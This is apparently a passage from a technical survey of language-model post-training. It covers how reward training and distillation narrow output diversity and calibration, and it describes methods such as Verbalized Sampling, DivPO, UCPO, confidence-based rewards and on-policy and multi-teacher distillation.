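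Replies to unrelated requests have a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2, but that is too low a baseline for these figures, because any two sensible answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore measured the similarity of pairs of replies that answer the same request with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them exceeded 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' experiments, 61.2 per cent of same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, two to three times as many. Some convergence remains against this stricter baseline, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

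In the dispute over the best-known example, the evidence counts partly against both sides. Jiang and colleagues plotted replies to a request for a metaphor about time and saw two groups, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had a language model label 2,150 replies that Jiang's team had collected from 43 models. The river appeared in 90.2 per cent and weaving in only 3.3 per cent, with a long tail of rarer metaphors. The description of two clusters was wrong, but most replies still used the same metaphor. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tested, so it does not represent the others well.

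Nobody yet knows how varied human answers to the same requests would be. A model that very often compares time to a river may be reproducing what people write, since the river is among the oldest metaphors for time. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the ones they received.

They also tested reworded prompts, which changed the spread of replies more clearly than they added new ideas. Asking models to be a poet known for startling imagery raised the average within-model effective rank, a measure of how many directions the replies' embeddings spread in, from 17.4 to 28.9. Among replies with an identifiable idea, the share using the most common one fell from 48 per cent to about 35 per cent under the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically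 significant.

Versions of *Artificial Hivemind* differ on the remedy. The version that Schaeffer and colleagues quote calls for solving the problem in training. Another describes decoding methods as an important part of the solution and training as a further part that would spare users the effort.

*Artificial Hivemind* also provides evidence about the cause. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people judging each item. Reward models matched the average human rating much less closely on replies that people considered about equally good. A reward model therefore tends to give different scores to replies that deserve nearly the same one, and at a low $\beta$ even a small difference in score becomes a very large ratio of probabilities in the target distribution.

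### Raters' preference for familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, trace part of the loss to the raters. Psychologists have found that people like what they have met before and judge text that is easy to process to be truer and better. If raters do this when they compare replies, the reward contains a bonus for typical text. Zhang and colleagues measure typicality by the log-probability that a base model gives to the reply. The reward then becomes

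$$r(x,y) = v(x,y) + b(x) + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

where $v$ is the reply's real usefulness, $b$ is a term that depends only on the prompt, and $\alpha$ is the strength of the bias. The optimum of penalised reward has a log-probability of $\log \pi_{\text{ref}} + r/\beta$ plus a constant. Substituting the biased reward and collecting the terms in $\log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}\, e^{v(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \gamma = 1 + \frac{\alpha}{\beta}$$

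Among replies of equal real value, the exponential cancels and only the power $\gamma$ remains. If $\alpha$ is positive, $\gamma$ is greater than 1, which has the same effect as lowering the temperature over whole replies.

In the laptop example, the base model gives the checklist twice as often as the clarifying question. If the two are equally useful, this ratio stays at 2 for every $\beta$ when raters are unbiased, but grows as the penalty weakens when $\alpha = 0.1$.

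| β | γ | Checklists per clarifying question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.02 | 6 | 64 |
| 0.01 | 11 | 2,048 |

A reward model that learned the raters' choices perfectly would also learn the bias, so a better reward model, a better optimiser or more comparisons from the same kind of rater would not help.

Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias on 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a public collection of ratings. The replies in each pair had the same rating for correctness but could differ in overall helpfulness. The fitted $\alpha$ was 0.57 ± 0.07 with log-probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B Base and 0.65 ± 0.07 with those from GLM 4.5 Base. So raters favour text that is more probable under a base model, beyond what correctness explains.

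The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. First, usefulness includes more than correctness, and a predictable reply may also be clearer, in which case part of the fitted $\alpha$ reflects sound judgement rather than bias. Second, the fit uses the average log-probability per token, while the formula for $\gamma$ uses the total for the whole reply, so we can't put 0.57 into the formula directly. The bias also cannot be the only cause of narrowing, because models lose variety in RLVR too, where a program gives the reward instead of a rater.

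### Asking for several answers at once

If the most typical reply to a request for one joke is a stereotyped joke, a different request may have a more useful typical reply. In Verbalized Sampling, the user asks the model for five replies, each with a probability, and tells it to sample them from the full distribution or from its tails. The model still gives its most typical response, but for this request that response is a varied set of jokes.

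In creative writing, asking for a distribution of responses raised diversity to between 1.6 and 2.1 times that of a direct request, and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's diversity. More capable models gained more. In another test, models asked directly to name a US state repeatedly answered California and Texas. Claude 4 Sonnet, when asked for a distribution, gave probabilities close to each state's frequency in a large collection of web text, with a KL divergence of 0.12. These results suggest that much of the original variety remains after post-training and that a suitable prompt can recover it.

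It is less clear that the probabilities matter. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compares Verbalized Sampling with a plain request to list all the answers to a question. When the models could give up to 100 answers, the plain request scored 92.4 per cent on coverage with Llama 8B and 92.8 with GPT-4o. The original Verbalized Sampling prompt scored 89.3 and 77.6. Part of that difference comes from where the instruction was placed, because the plain request also scored lower in the system message than in the user's prompt. For simple questions with many answers, asking for several at once seems to produce most of the benefit.

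### Training that rewards variety

A prompt doesn't change the policy, so the next user who asks for one joke still gets the usual joke. Developers have to change the training to change the default. The survey *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several methods, including DivPO (Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025), which keeps the DPO loss but chooses the preference pairs differently.

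DivPO samples a pool of replies to one prompt and splits it by quality. It uses the rarest good reply as the preferred one and the most common bad reply as the rejected one. Suppose 20 samples from the base model contain two checklists, one clarifying question, three pieces of wrong advice, six sarcastic remarks and eight cases of "Same problem here". An ordinary reward model would rank the checklist highest. DivPO chooses the clarifying question, which is just as acceptable and rarer, and rejects "Same problem here". If later rounds make the question more common than the checklist, DivPO will choose the checklist from the new samples, which works against a collapse onto either reply.

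DivPO's quality threshold matters because the rarest reply in a large pool is often a mistake. CRPO, another method in the survey, adds rewards for novelty and surprise to the reward for usefulness, so the developer must decide how much usefulness to give up for a surprising reply. With DivPO, the developer makes the same trade-off by setting the threshold.

An assistant's narrowness clearly hurts when it has to play the user. Developers test assistants in simulated conversations, and the cheapest way to simulate the user is to have another assistant play the part. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous et al., 2025) found that assistants do this badly, and that better assistants do it worse. Real users write tersely, reveal what they want a bit at a time, and leave when they have had enough, whereas assistants have learned to be clear, complete and cooperative. Naous and colleagues instead trained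 models on the user's side of real conversations. These models behaved more like people, and an assistant solved fewer problems when talking to them than when talking to another assistant playing the user. A developer who relies on assistants as test users will therefore overestimate how well the product works. This also matters for training methods such as CollabLLM that take their rewards from simulated conversations.

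Prompting may recover some of the missing behaviour here as well. Zhang and colleagues simulated people being asked to donate money. With Verbalized Sampling, the donation amounts came much closer to the human distribution, and the simulated people more often resisted or changed their minds.

### Solution coverage and repeated attempts

On problems with a checkable answer, researchers measure the loss with pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts is

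$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

and a benchmark reports the average over its problems. Because a small $p$ is enough at large $k$, two models can change places as $k$ grows. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 10 per cent of the time, while a reward-trained model solves one of them 90 per cent of the time and the other never. Pass@1 is 0.10 for the base model and 0.45 for the trained one. From seven attempts onwards, the base model is ahead, and it approaches 1 while the trained model stays at 0.5.

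Yue and colleagues (2025) found this pattern when they tested whether reinforcement learning gives language models reasoning ability beyond the base model's. The RLVR models were ahead at pass@1, and their base models were ahead at large $k$. They concluded that RLVR mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. Sharpened sampling from base models raises accuracy without any reward, which fits this conclusion.

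A high pass@k does not prove that a model can reason its way to the answer. Many of these studies use AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed at random would have a pass@k of 6 per cent with 64 attempts and 64 per cent with 1,024. Language models guess much better than that, so at very large $k$ some of the base model's successes may be luck, and a researcher has to read the working to find out. Coverage is also useful in practice only when something can pick out the right answer from the attempts, and for a user who reads a single answer, the relevant measure is pass@1.

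RLVR can sometimes teach a model to solve new problems, so the conclusion that it adds nothing new is also too general. ProRL (NVIDIA, 2025) trained a model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, with a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. The trained model beat its base model across many values of $k$ and solved some kinds of problem that the base model failed on in every attempt. The gains tended to be largest where the base model was weak. The two studies are compatible if short training on familiar mathematics mostly changes how often the model produces solutions it already had, while long training on less familiar tasks can produce new ones.

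*From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) compares reinforcement learning with SFT, using 7-billion-parameter models and the AIME problems of 2024 and 2025. Both kinds of training reduced the variety of answers, and reinforcement learning reduced it much more. The researchers also listed the problems that each model failed to solve in any of its attempts. The list was longer for the reinforcement learning model than for the SFT model. With either kind of training, a model could solve some problems that the base model had missed and fail on others that the base model had solved. A single pass@k figure shows only the net effect of these gains and losses.

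Theoretical work hasn't settled whether RLVR has to narrow a model. In *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) used GRPO to train a very small policy with three correct outputs. Even when the three started equally likely, chance differences in the samples grew until one output dominated. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026) proves that, in a different simplified model, reinforcement learning ends with a balanced distribution over the answers. Both results can be right, because with a right-or-wrong reward, the division of probability among the correct answers depends on the details of training.

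### Spreading probability over the correct answers

Uniform-Correct Policy Optimisation (UCPO) removes that freedom by adding a preference for an even division. Let $Z$ be the probability that the model answers a prompt correctly, $q$ its distribution over the correct answers alone, and $u$ the uniform distribution over them. The objective for one prompt is

$$\log Z - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u \,\|\, q)$$

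The first term rewards correctness. The second is a forward KL whose target contains only correct answers, so unlike a forward KL from the reference model, it does not preserve that model's mistakes. For any positive $\tau$, the unique optimum gives only correct answers, each equally often.

In practice, the program takes the $n$ correct samples in a group and changes how much each one counts. GRPO gives them equal weight. UCPO gives sample $i$ the weight

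$$w_i = \frac{1-\tau}{n} + \tau\, \frac{1/\hat q_i}{\sum_j 1/\hat q_j}$$

where $\hat q_i$ is the model's probability for that sample divided by the total for all the correct samples. If a group contains two correct solutions and the model finds one four times as likely as the other, $\tau = 0.5$ gives the likelier one a weight of 0.35 and the rarer one 0.65. The weights still add up to 1, so correct answers as a whole get the same push as before.

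Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks. The table gives averages in per cent.

| Starting model | GRPO, pass@1 | UCPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@64 | UCPO, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

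UCPO raised pass@64 by 3.5 to 4.8 points. Pass@1 hardly changed for the two larger models, but fell by 2 points for the smallest. The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's largest gain on a single benchmark was 10 points on AIME 2024, or three more of the 30 problems solved. A simpler method that adds an entropy bonus to the advantage reached 83.1 per cent at pass@64 on the same model, almost as high as UCPO, but scored over a point lower at pass@1.

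Correct solutions also became more varied. On average, the share of a correct solution's mathematical expressions that appeared in none of the other correct solutions rose from 0.182 to 0.215. With the entropy bonus, the share was 0.181, which suggests that the bonus spread probability without producing different solutions.

UCPO covers more problems than GRPO, but because the main comparison is with other kinds of reward training, it is unclear how much of the gap that Yue and colleagues found has closed. UCPO also cannot restore a solution that the model no longer samples, and a solution with a probability of 1 per cent appears in a group of eight samples only about 8 per cent of the time. Long texts can differ in probability by many orders of magnitude, so the formula may give nearly all of the extra weight to one rambling solution unless the program adjusts for length.

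*Beyond Mode Collapse*, by Li and colleagues, suggests that wider search can also improve the quality of single answers. Their method, DMPO, sets a target distribution over each group of sampled answers, in which probability rises exponentially with reward. It then penalises the squared difference between this target and the model's relative preferences. They tested it on tasks such as finding a short route through many cities, where valid answers are easy to find but good ones are rare, and a model that settles on the first valid route will not discover a shorter one. On the text version of these tasks, DMPO's solutions averaged 43.9 per cent of the quality of near-optimal ones, compared with 40.1 per cent for GRPO's. Li and colleagues present the method as an approximation to forward KL, but the target covers only answers that the model has just sampled, so, like UCPO, it cannot account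 for answers outside that sample.

### Calibration and the pull towards certainty

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are right. Researchers measure calibration by sorting answers into bands by confidence, calculating the accuracy in each band, and averaging the gaps between confidence and accuracy. The confidence may be the probability of the answer's tokens or a number that the model writes in its reply, and these can differ for the same answer.

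The standard example of lost calibration is OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which plotted confidence against accuracy on multiple-choice exam questions. The points lay close to the diagonal, where the two are equal, before post-training and much further from it afterwards. *RLHF Deciphered*, a 2024 survey, similarly says that pretrained models are often well calibrated and that RLHF may undo this by skewing the distribution towards answers that were already likely.

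A question with three options shows why. Suppose the evidence available to a model supports probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for them. A model that samples in those proportions is calibrated but right only 46 per cent of the time, because it often picks one of the less likely options. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the best policy always picks the first option and is right 60 per cent of the time. With a KL penalty at $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum picks it 97 per cent of the time. Narrowing is desirable here because the user gets better answers. But the model now assigns a token probability of 97 per cent to an answer that is right 60 per cent of the time, because that probability now reflects how often the model gives the answer.

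Overconfidence can also arise without reward training. In the earlier table, the overtrained SFT model's token entropy fell from 0.184 to 0.024, while its accuracy rose by only 0.6 points. Entropy doesn't directly measure calibration, but such a large drop with so little gain in accuracy is a warning sign of overconfidence.

### Scoring that rewards guessing

An assistant could still tell users in words how sure it is, but the usual scoring doesn't reward this. Kalai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks give 1 for a right answer and 0 for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A guess with a 5 per cent chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than "I don't know". In RLVR, a reward of 1 or 0 encourages guessing during training in the same way.

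They propose telling the model a confidence threshold $t$ and subtracting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then has an expected score of

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points, and a model that is 60 per cent sure should abstain. The rule depends on the reward being accurate, since a reward model that values hedging for its own sake may produce evasive answers like InstructGPT's.

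A threshold only separates answers from abstentions. Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, reward the stated confidence directly. The model gives an answer and a number $c$ between 0 and 1, and receives

$$z - (c - z)^2$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared error is a proper scoring rule, like the log loss in pretraining, so for a given answer the expected reward is highest when $c$ equals the true chance of being right. In the example with three options, the first option with an honest confidence of 0.6 has an expected reward of 0.36. Claiming certainty lowers this to 0.20. Choosing the second option with an honest 0.3 earns only 0.09.

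In general, an honest answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p^2$ on average, so the model does best to give its most likely answer and state its true confidence. Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With a logarithmic score instead of the squared one, an honest answer with a 10 per cent chance of being right would earn −0.23 on average, so the model would do better to give a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of zero, which would earn 0.

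The reward also favours confidence that varies with the question. Suppose a model is right 90 per cent of the time on half its questions and 30 per cent on the other half. If it always states 60 per cent, it is calibrated overall, but users can't tell which answers are more likely to be right, and its average reward is 0.36. If it states 90 per cent on the first half and 30 per cent on the second, its average reward is 0.45. Damani and colleagues report that ordinary reward training made calibration worse, while this reward improved it without reducing accuracy, including on tasks outside the training data.

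## Learning from a teacher on the model's own replies

The rewards described so far give each reply one number, however long the reply is. A developer who already has a better model can get much more information from it: a probability for every possible next token at every position. In distillation, the better model is the teacher, and a student model learns to match its probabilities.

Distillation also makes the effect of mode-seeking easier to isolate than reward training does, because the teacher's distribution is the target whichever divergence the developer chooses. In reward training, changing the penalty also changes the target distribution.

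### Whose text and which divergence

The training program compares the student's next-token distribution with the teacher's at each position in some text. The developer chooses who writes that text and whether to measure the difference by forward or reverse KL. SFT combines other people's text with forward KL. On-policy distillation usually combines the student's own text with reverse KL. The other two combinations are possible if the teacher's probabilities are available.

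The usual combinations come from the chain rule. With $\pi_T$ for the teacher and $c_t$ for the prompt and the tokens before position $t$,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c_t) \,\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid c_t)\big)\right]$$

The reverse KL between whole replies therefore requires text from the student, and the forward KL requires text from the teacher. But *Divergence Controls Entropy in Distillation* (Zucchet and Linderman, 2026) points out that if we define the loss token by token from the start, we can choose the divergence and the source of the text independently.

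### Errors that build up

SFT gives a model no practice in continuing from its own mistakes, a gap that researchers call exposure bias.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a mistake at each token while the text so far is sound, and never recovers after its first mistake. On average, 107 tokens of a 500-token reply come at or after that mistake. In a 1,000-token reply the average is 368, more than three times as many. A model that made mistakes at the same rate but recovered at once would average only 0.5 bad tokens in the shorter reply and 1 in the longer. Loss on held-out expert text doesn't measure this difference, because that text contains none of the models' mistakes.

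Ross and colleagues proposed a method called DAgger in 2011 to fix this problem. The learner acts, and an expert shows what it should have done in the situations it reached. On-policy distillation applies the same idea to text, with the teacher model as the expert.

### How on-policy distillation works

One training step has four parts.

1. The student writes a reply to a prompt.
2. The teacher processes that reply in a single pass, without writing anything, and gives the probability of each token the student chose.
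3. The program calculates a reward for each token, $r_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)$.
4. The program raises the probability of tokens with a positive reward and lowers that of tokens with a negative one.

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.1, the reward is −1.61. If the student gave it 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the reward is 1.10. The average total reward over the student's own samples is minus the reverse KL, so it is never positive and is zero only when the student matches the teacher.

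The update follows from the gradient of the reverse KL. Differentiating $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y) \log(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_T(y))$ gives two terms. One of them is the gradient of $\sum_y \pi_\theta(y)$, which is zero because probabilities always sum to 1. In the other, we can write $\nabla \pi_\theta$ as $\pi_\theta \nabla \log \pi_\theta$ and split both logarithms into tokens:

$$-\nabla_\theta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\Big(\sum_{t'} r_{t'}\Big)\Big(\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)\Big)\right]$$

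The product pairs each token's gradient with the reward of every token in the reply. Rewards from earlier tokens cancel on average, since they are already fixed when the student draws token $t$, and the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)$ over that draw is zero. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\sum_t \Big(\sum_{t' \ge t} r_{t'}\Big) \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid c_t)\right]$$

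Most programs drop the later rewards as well and multiply each token's gradient by $r_t$ alone. This makes the gradient biased but much less noisy. *Revisiting On-Policy Distillation* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a reply doubles in length, the worst-case bound on the gradient's variance grows 4-fold without the later rewards and 16-fold with them.

The bias matters when the student cannot learn part of what the teacher does. Suppose both models begin half their replies with "First" and half with "Is". The student matches the teacher after "First", but after "Is" it gives probability 0.9 to a token that the teacher gives 0.1, and it lacks the capacity to improve. The full gradient would lower the probability of "Is" from 0.50 to 0.15, so the student would mostly avoid an opening it handles badly. The shortened gradient leaves that probability at 0.50, because the two models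 already agree on the opening token, so its reward is zero.

MiniLLM (Gu and colleagues, 2023) trained students on their own replies with reverse KL, and included the rewards of later tokens when updating each token. GKD (Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) let developers choose the divergence and mix the student's replies with fixed text, but left each token's effect on later ones out of the update. In 2025, Thinking Machines Lab simplified the method by using the log-ratio of the teacher's and student's probabilities for each sampled token as the advantage in ordinary reinforcement learning software.

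*Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) cites results from Thinking Machines Lab and from the developers of Qwen3 in which this kind of training matched reinforcement learning on mathematics with a tenth of the compute. This reduction in compute depends on already having a teacher model.

Jin and colleagues also ran GKD with forward KL throughout, varying only the mix of text. Average accuracy on MATH500 was 64.5 per cent at a mixing weight of 0.5, 65.3 at 0.8, and 67.2 when all the text came from the student. Training on the student's own text therefore helped even without reverse KL.

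### Which choice lowers entropy

On-policy distillation often leaves a student with lower entropy than its teacher. To find out whether the choice of text or the choice of divergence is responsible, Zucchet and Linderman trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on mathematics problems with all four combinations, and repeated this with teachers of three sizes.

For every teacher and both sources of text, forward KL raised the student's entropy and reverse KL lowered it. Training on the student's own text gave slightly higher entropy than training on the teacher's text, but the choice of text had only a third to a half as much effect as the choice of divergence. So the lower entropy comes mainly from applying reverse KL to each token, and on-policy sampling makes the drop slightly smaller. Each curve comes from a single run, although the pattern was the same for all three teachers.

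This is stronger evidence for a mode-seeking effect than the experiments on KL penalties in reward training. But it depends on the student starting far from the teacher, as a small base model does when its teacher was trained as an assistant. Zucchet and Linderman prove that forward and reverse KL have nearly the same gradient when the student is already close to the teacher. The evidence also relies on token entropy, which is a poor guide to the variety of whole answers.

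They also give an exact result for forward KL. Suppose training has reached an optimum, and we multiply all the scores that the network's last layer gives to tokens by a number slightly above or below 1. The loss cannot fall, which requires the average score of the tokens in the data to equal the average score of tokens drawn from the model. The model's average entropy is then equal to its cross-entropy loss, so

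$$\bar H(\pi_\theta) = \bar H(\pi_T) + \bar D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_T \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

where the bars mean averages over positions in the training text. For pretraining, the "teacher" is the distribution of the text itself. A model that fits its data poorly therefore ends up too uncertain on average, never too confident. Zucchet and Linderman checked this on the OLMo 2 models, and entropy closely matched the loss both after pretraining and after SFT, on the data that each model had last trained on.

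Reverse KL has no such rule. In a small artificial model, it lowered entropy on most tasks but raised entropy when the task was far too hard for the student. The researchers did not see that increase in language models.

The choice of divergence matters more in self-distillation, where the teacher is the student with extra information in its prompt, such as feedback on an earlier attempt. This information already makes the teacher's output less varied. If the teacher is repeatedly updated from the student, each loss of entropy carries over to the next teacher. In tests on chemistry questions, entropy collapsed under reverse KL, and also when the teacher was always the latest version of the student. Entropy stayed stable with a mixture of forward and reverse KL and a teacher that changed slowly.

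### When the teacher's signal misleads

A reward for every token is useful only if the teacher's probability is informative about the quality of the reply. Fu and colleagues found three ways this condition fails when they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics with a teacher built from the same model.

Most of the sampled tokens had negative rewards, so a few tokens with positive rewards dominated training. Some of these positive tokens were filler words that contributed little to the solution.

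The teacher was also unreliable on text it would not have written. When the student got stuck repeating a phrase, the teacher gave the repetitions high probability, so the student received almost no penalty for them. Holtzman and colleagues had found the same tendency in GPT-2.

The remaining fault was that the student and the teacher could split the same text into different tokens. If the student writes a marker as three tokens and the teacher would have split it elsewhere, the teacher gives the first token a low probability, even though both splits spell the same marker.

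Fu and colleagues replaced the single sampled token with the teacher's most probable tokens at each position. They rescaled both models' probabilities over this set and calculated the reverse KL between the resulting distributions. They also restricted sampling to more likely tokens.

| Model or training | Average on five mathematics tests |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 28.2 |
| Sampled-token distillation | 36.4 |
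| The same, ignoring problematic special tokens | 40.7 |
| Teacher's most probable tokens | 41.7 |
| Teacher | 56.0 |

Ignoring the mismatched markers accounts for 4.3 of the 5.3 points gained over the basic method. The paper's headline gain of 19.8 per cent comes from a different run that alternated mathematics with a household game. That gain is relative to a baseline that did not ignore the mismatched markers.

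Rescaling has a weakness too. If the teacher gives its top two tokens 0.6 and 0.3 and the student gives them 0.2 and 0.1, the rescaled distributions are identical and the loss is zero, although the student has put 0.7 of its probability elsewhere. Adding up the reverse KL terms for the two tokens without rescaling is worse, because the sum is −0.33, lower than the zero for a perfect match. Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, correct that sum by adding the teacher's probability for each token and subtracting the student's. The loss here becomes 0.27, and it is lowest when the two models agree.

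For agents that act over many turns, a bad action also changes what the student sees next. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *UOPD* using ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, without training either model. The student completed about 14 per cent of tasks alone. Success rose to 16 per cent when the teacher replaced one of the student's actions at a random turn, and to 26 per cent when it replaced one to which it gave low probability.

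Their training method therefore lets the teacher take over at such turns and trains the student on the teacher's action by SFT. Minimising the usual log-ratio loss there would push the student away from the teacher, because the loss averaged over the teacher's own actions equals minus the forward KL. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, the method improved the score by up to 15.8 per cent relative to ordinary on-policy distillation.

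### Adding forward KL where the teacher is uncertain

Jin and colleagues looked at positions where the teacher had several plausible continuations. With an 8-billion-parameter teacher, 18.5 per cent of tokens had an entropy of at least 1.0. After on-policy distillation with reverse KL, only 6.8 per cent of the 1.7-billion-parameter student's tokens had an entropy that high.

Their method keeps the reverse KL loss on every token and adds a forward KL loss on the 15 to 20 per cent of tokens where the teacher's entropy exceeds 0.8. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, so the teacher is less certain than that on these tokens.

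| Student | Gain in average accuracy | Gain in pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 1.16 | 1.37 |
| 1.7 billion | 0.99 | 2.39 |
| 4 billion | 1.80 | 5.05 |

The gains are percentage points over ordinary on-policy distillation, averaged over six sets of mathematics problems. The larger gains in pass@8 suggest the students found more varied solutions. A general entropy bonus kept entropy about as high but mostly gave lower accuracy. It also left the student further from the teacher at the uncertain positions. It therefore matters which tokens receive the extra probability.

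It is less clear that the choice of positions matters much. Adding forward KL at every position gave nearly the same results on several tests and a better pass@8 on AIME 2025, though by only one problem out of 30.

### Keeping only the sign

Lin, Long and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Really Need KL Divergence for On-Policy Distillation*, kept only the sign of the reward. A token gets +1 if the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does, and −1 if lower.

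The experiments compared the sign with the usual log-ratio on five pairs of models for mathematics and two for code. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 student averaged 65.1 per cent accuracy in mathematics with the sign and 64.1 with the log-ratio. The two methods were also within a point of each other on the other six pairs, and the log-ratio was sometimes ahead.

Lin and colleagues gave +1 to tokens to which the teacher assigned at least 2.2 times the student's probability, and zero to all others. This used less than 1.5 per cent of tokens, yet raised the student's accuracy from 42.0 to 64.5 per cent. When they gave +1 to every token, including those to which the student assigned a much higher probability than the teacher did, accuracy fell to 40.3 per cent.

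Lin and colleagues attribute the result to repetition. The student keeps returning to similar positions, and once its probability for a token exceeds the teacher's, the next update changes sign and lowers that probability.

They conclude that matching the teacher's distribution is not the key factor. The experiment shows that training can do without the size of the KL signal, but the sign alone still makes the teacher's distribution the target. If each token has its own adjustable score and none has zero probability, the average update vanishes only when all the signs are equal. They can't all be positive or all negative, because each model's probabilities sum to 1, so they must all be zero, which means the student's distribution equals the teacher's.

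### Merging several teachers

Reinforcement learning for mathematics, software and instruction-following needs different rewards and settings, and training a model in one domain can make it worse in another. Multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) trains a specialist model for each domain and then combines them. Ma and colleagues, who worked with Xiaomi, describe the method in three stages.

They first train one general model by SFT. They then train separate copies of it with reinforcement learning, each in its own domain, and these copies become the teachers. In the last stage, the SFT model becomes the student and writes replies to prompts from all the domains. The teacher for the prompt's domain gives each token in the reply a reward, limited to between −5 and 5.

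Ma and colleagues compared this with other ways of combining abilities in Qwen3-30B-A3B. They scored each domain on a scale where 0 is the SFT model's performance and 1 is the specialist's, then averaged the scores over mathematics, instruction-following and software.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| MOPD | 0.937 |
| Reinforcement learning on all domains together | 0.882 |
| Adding up the specialists' weight changes | 0.857 |
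| SFT on the specialists' replies | 0.824 |
| Reinforcement learning on one domain after another | 0.775 |
| Averaging the specialists' weights | 0.328 |

The comparison with SFT is the most relevant here because both methods use the same teachers. MOPD solved 50.4 per cent of software tasks against 45.8 per cent for SFT, but SFT did better on one of the two instruction tests. The methods differ in both the text they train on and the divergence they minimise, so these results do not show which of the two caused the differences in scores.

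MOPD needed about 25,000 to 30,000 samples per domain to reach the specialists' level in instruction-following and software, whereas joint reinforcement learning needed 150,000 to 180,000. MOPD's count excludes the roughly 150,000 to 175,000 samples used to train each specialist. In practice, MOPD helps because teams can work on the specialists in parallel, and a failed run in one domain does not force the others to restart. On the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash, the merged model matched or beat its teachers on five of seven tests and fell short by 0.8 and 2.2 points on the other two.

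A stronger teacher can produce a worse student. When Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with the much larger Qwen3-235B-A22B, the student scored 51.6 per cent on AIME 2026, down from 54.5 before distillation. With the original teacher it had scored 65.3. The initial KL per token was about five times as high (0.19 instead of 0.04), and the student's entropy shrank during training. With a loss on the teacher's 64 most probable tokens, training broke down and the score fell below 1 per cent. The method seems to work reliably only with teachers trained from the same SFT model.

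XPeng, a carmaker, reports an even higher score for four specialists in *Turing LLM Post-Training* (2026). Its method compares the models on the teacher's most probable tokens and rescales the losses so that no teacher dominates. The average of 0.9988 is close to full retention (1.0), but a gain on agent tasks (1.14) offsets a loss on instruction-following (0.90). XPeng also chose the number of tokens that gave the best average, and other numbers gave averages as low as 0.93.

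Training on a mathematics prompt can still damage coding ability if only the mathematics teacher scores the reply. Lin and colleagues therefore score every token with all the teachers. The reward comes from the teacher for the prompt's domain, unless another teacher's score strongly conflicts with it, in which case the token gets no reward. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, this raised accuracy from 27.9 to 32.9 per cent. Most of the other gains over MOPD were below 2 points.

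### Forgetting earlier abilities

Any further training can damage a model's older skills. Two studies from 2025 found that reinforcement learning causes less of this damage than SFT. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal report that forgetting depends on how far the model's replies on the new task have moved from the old model's. They argue that on-policy training tends towards solutions close to the old model. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues) attributes the advantage to on-policy data rather than to the KL penalty.

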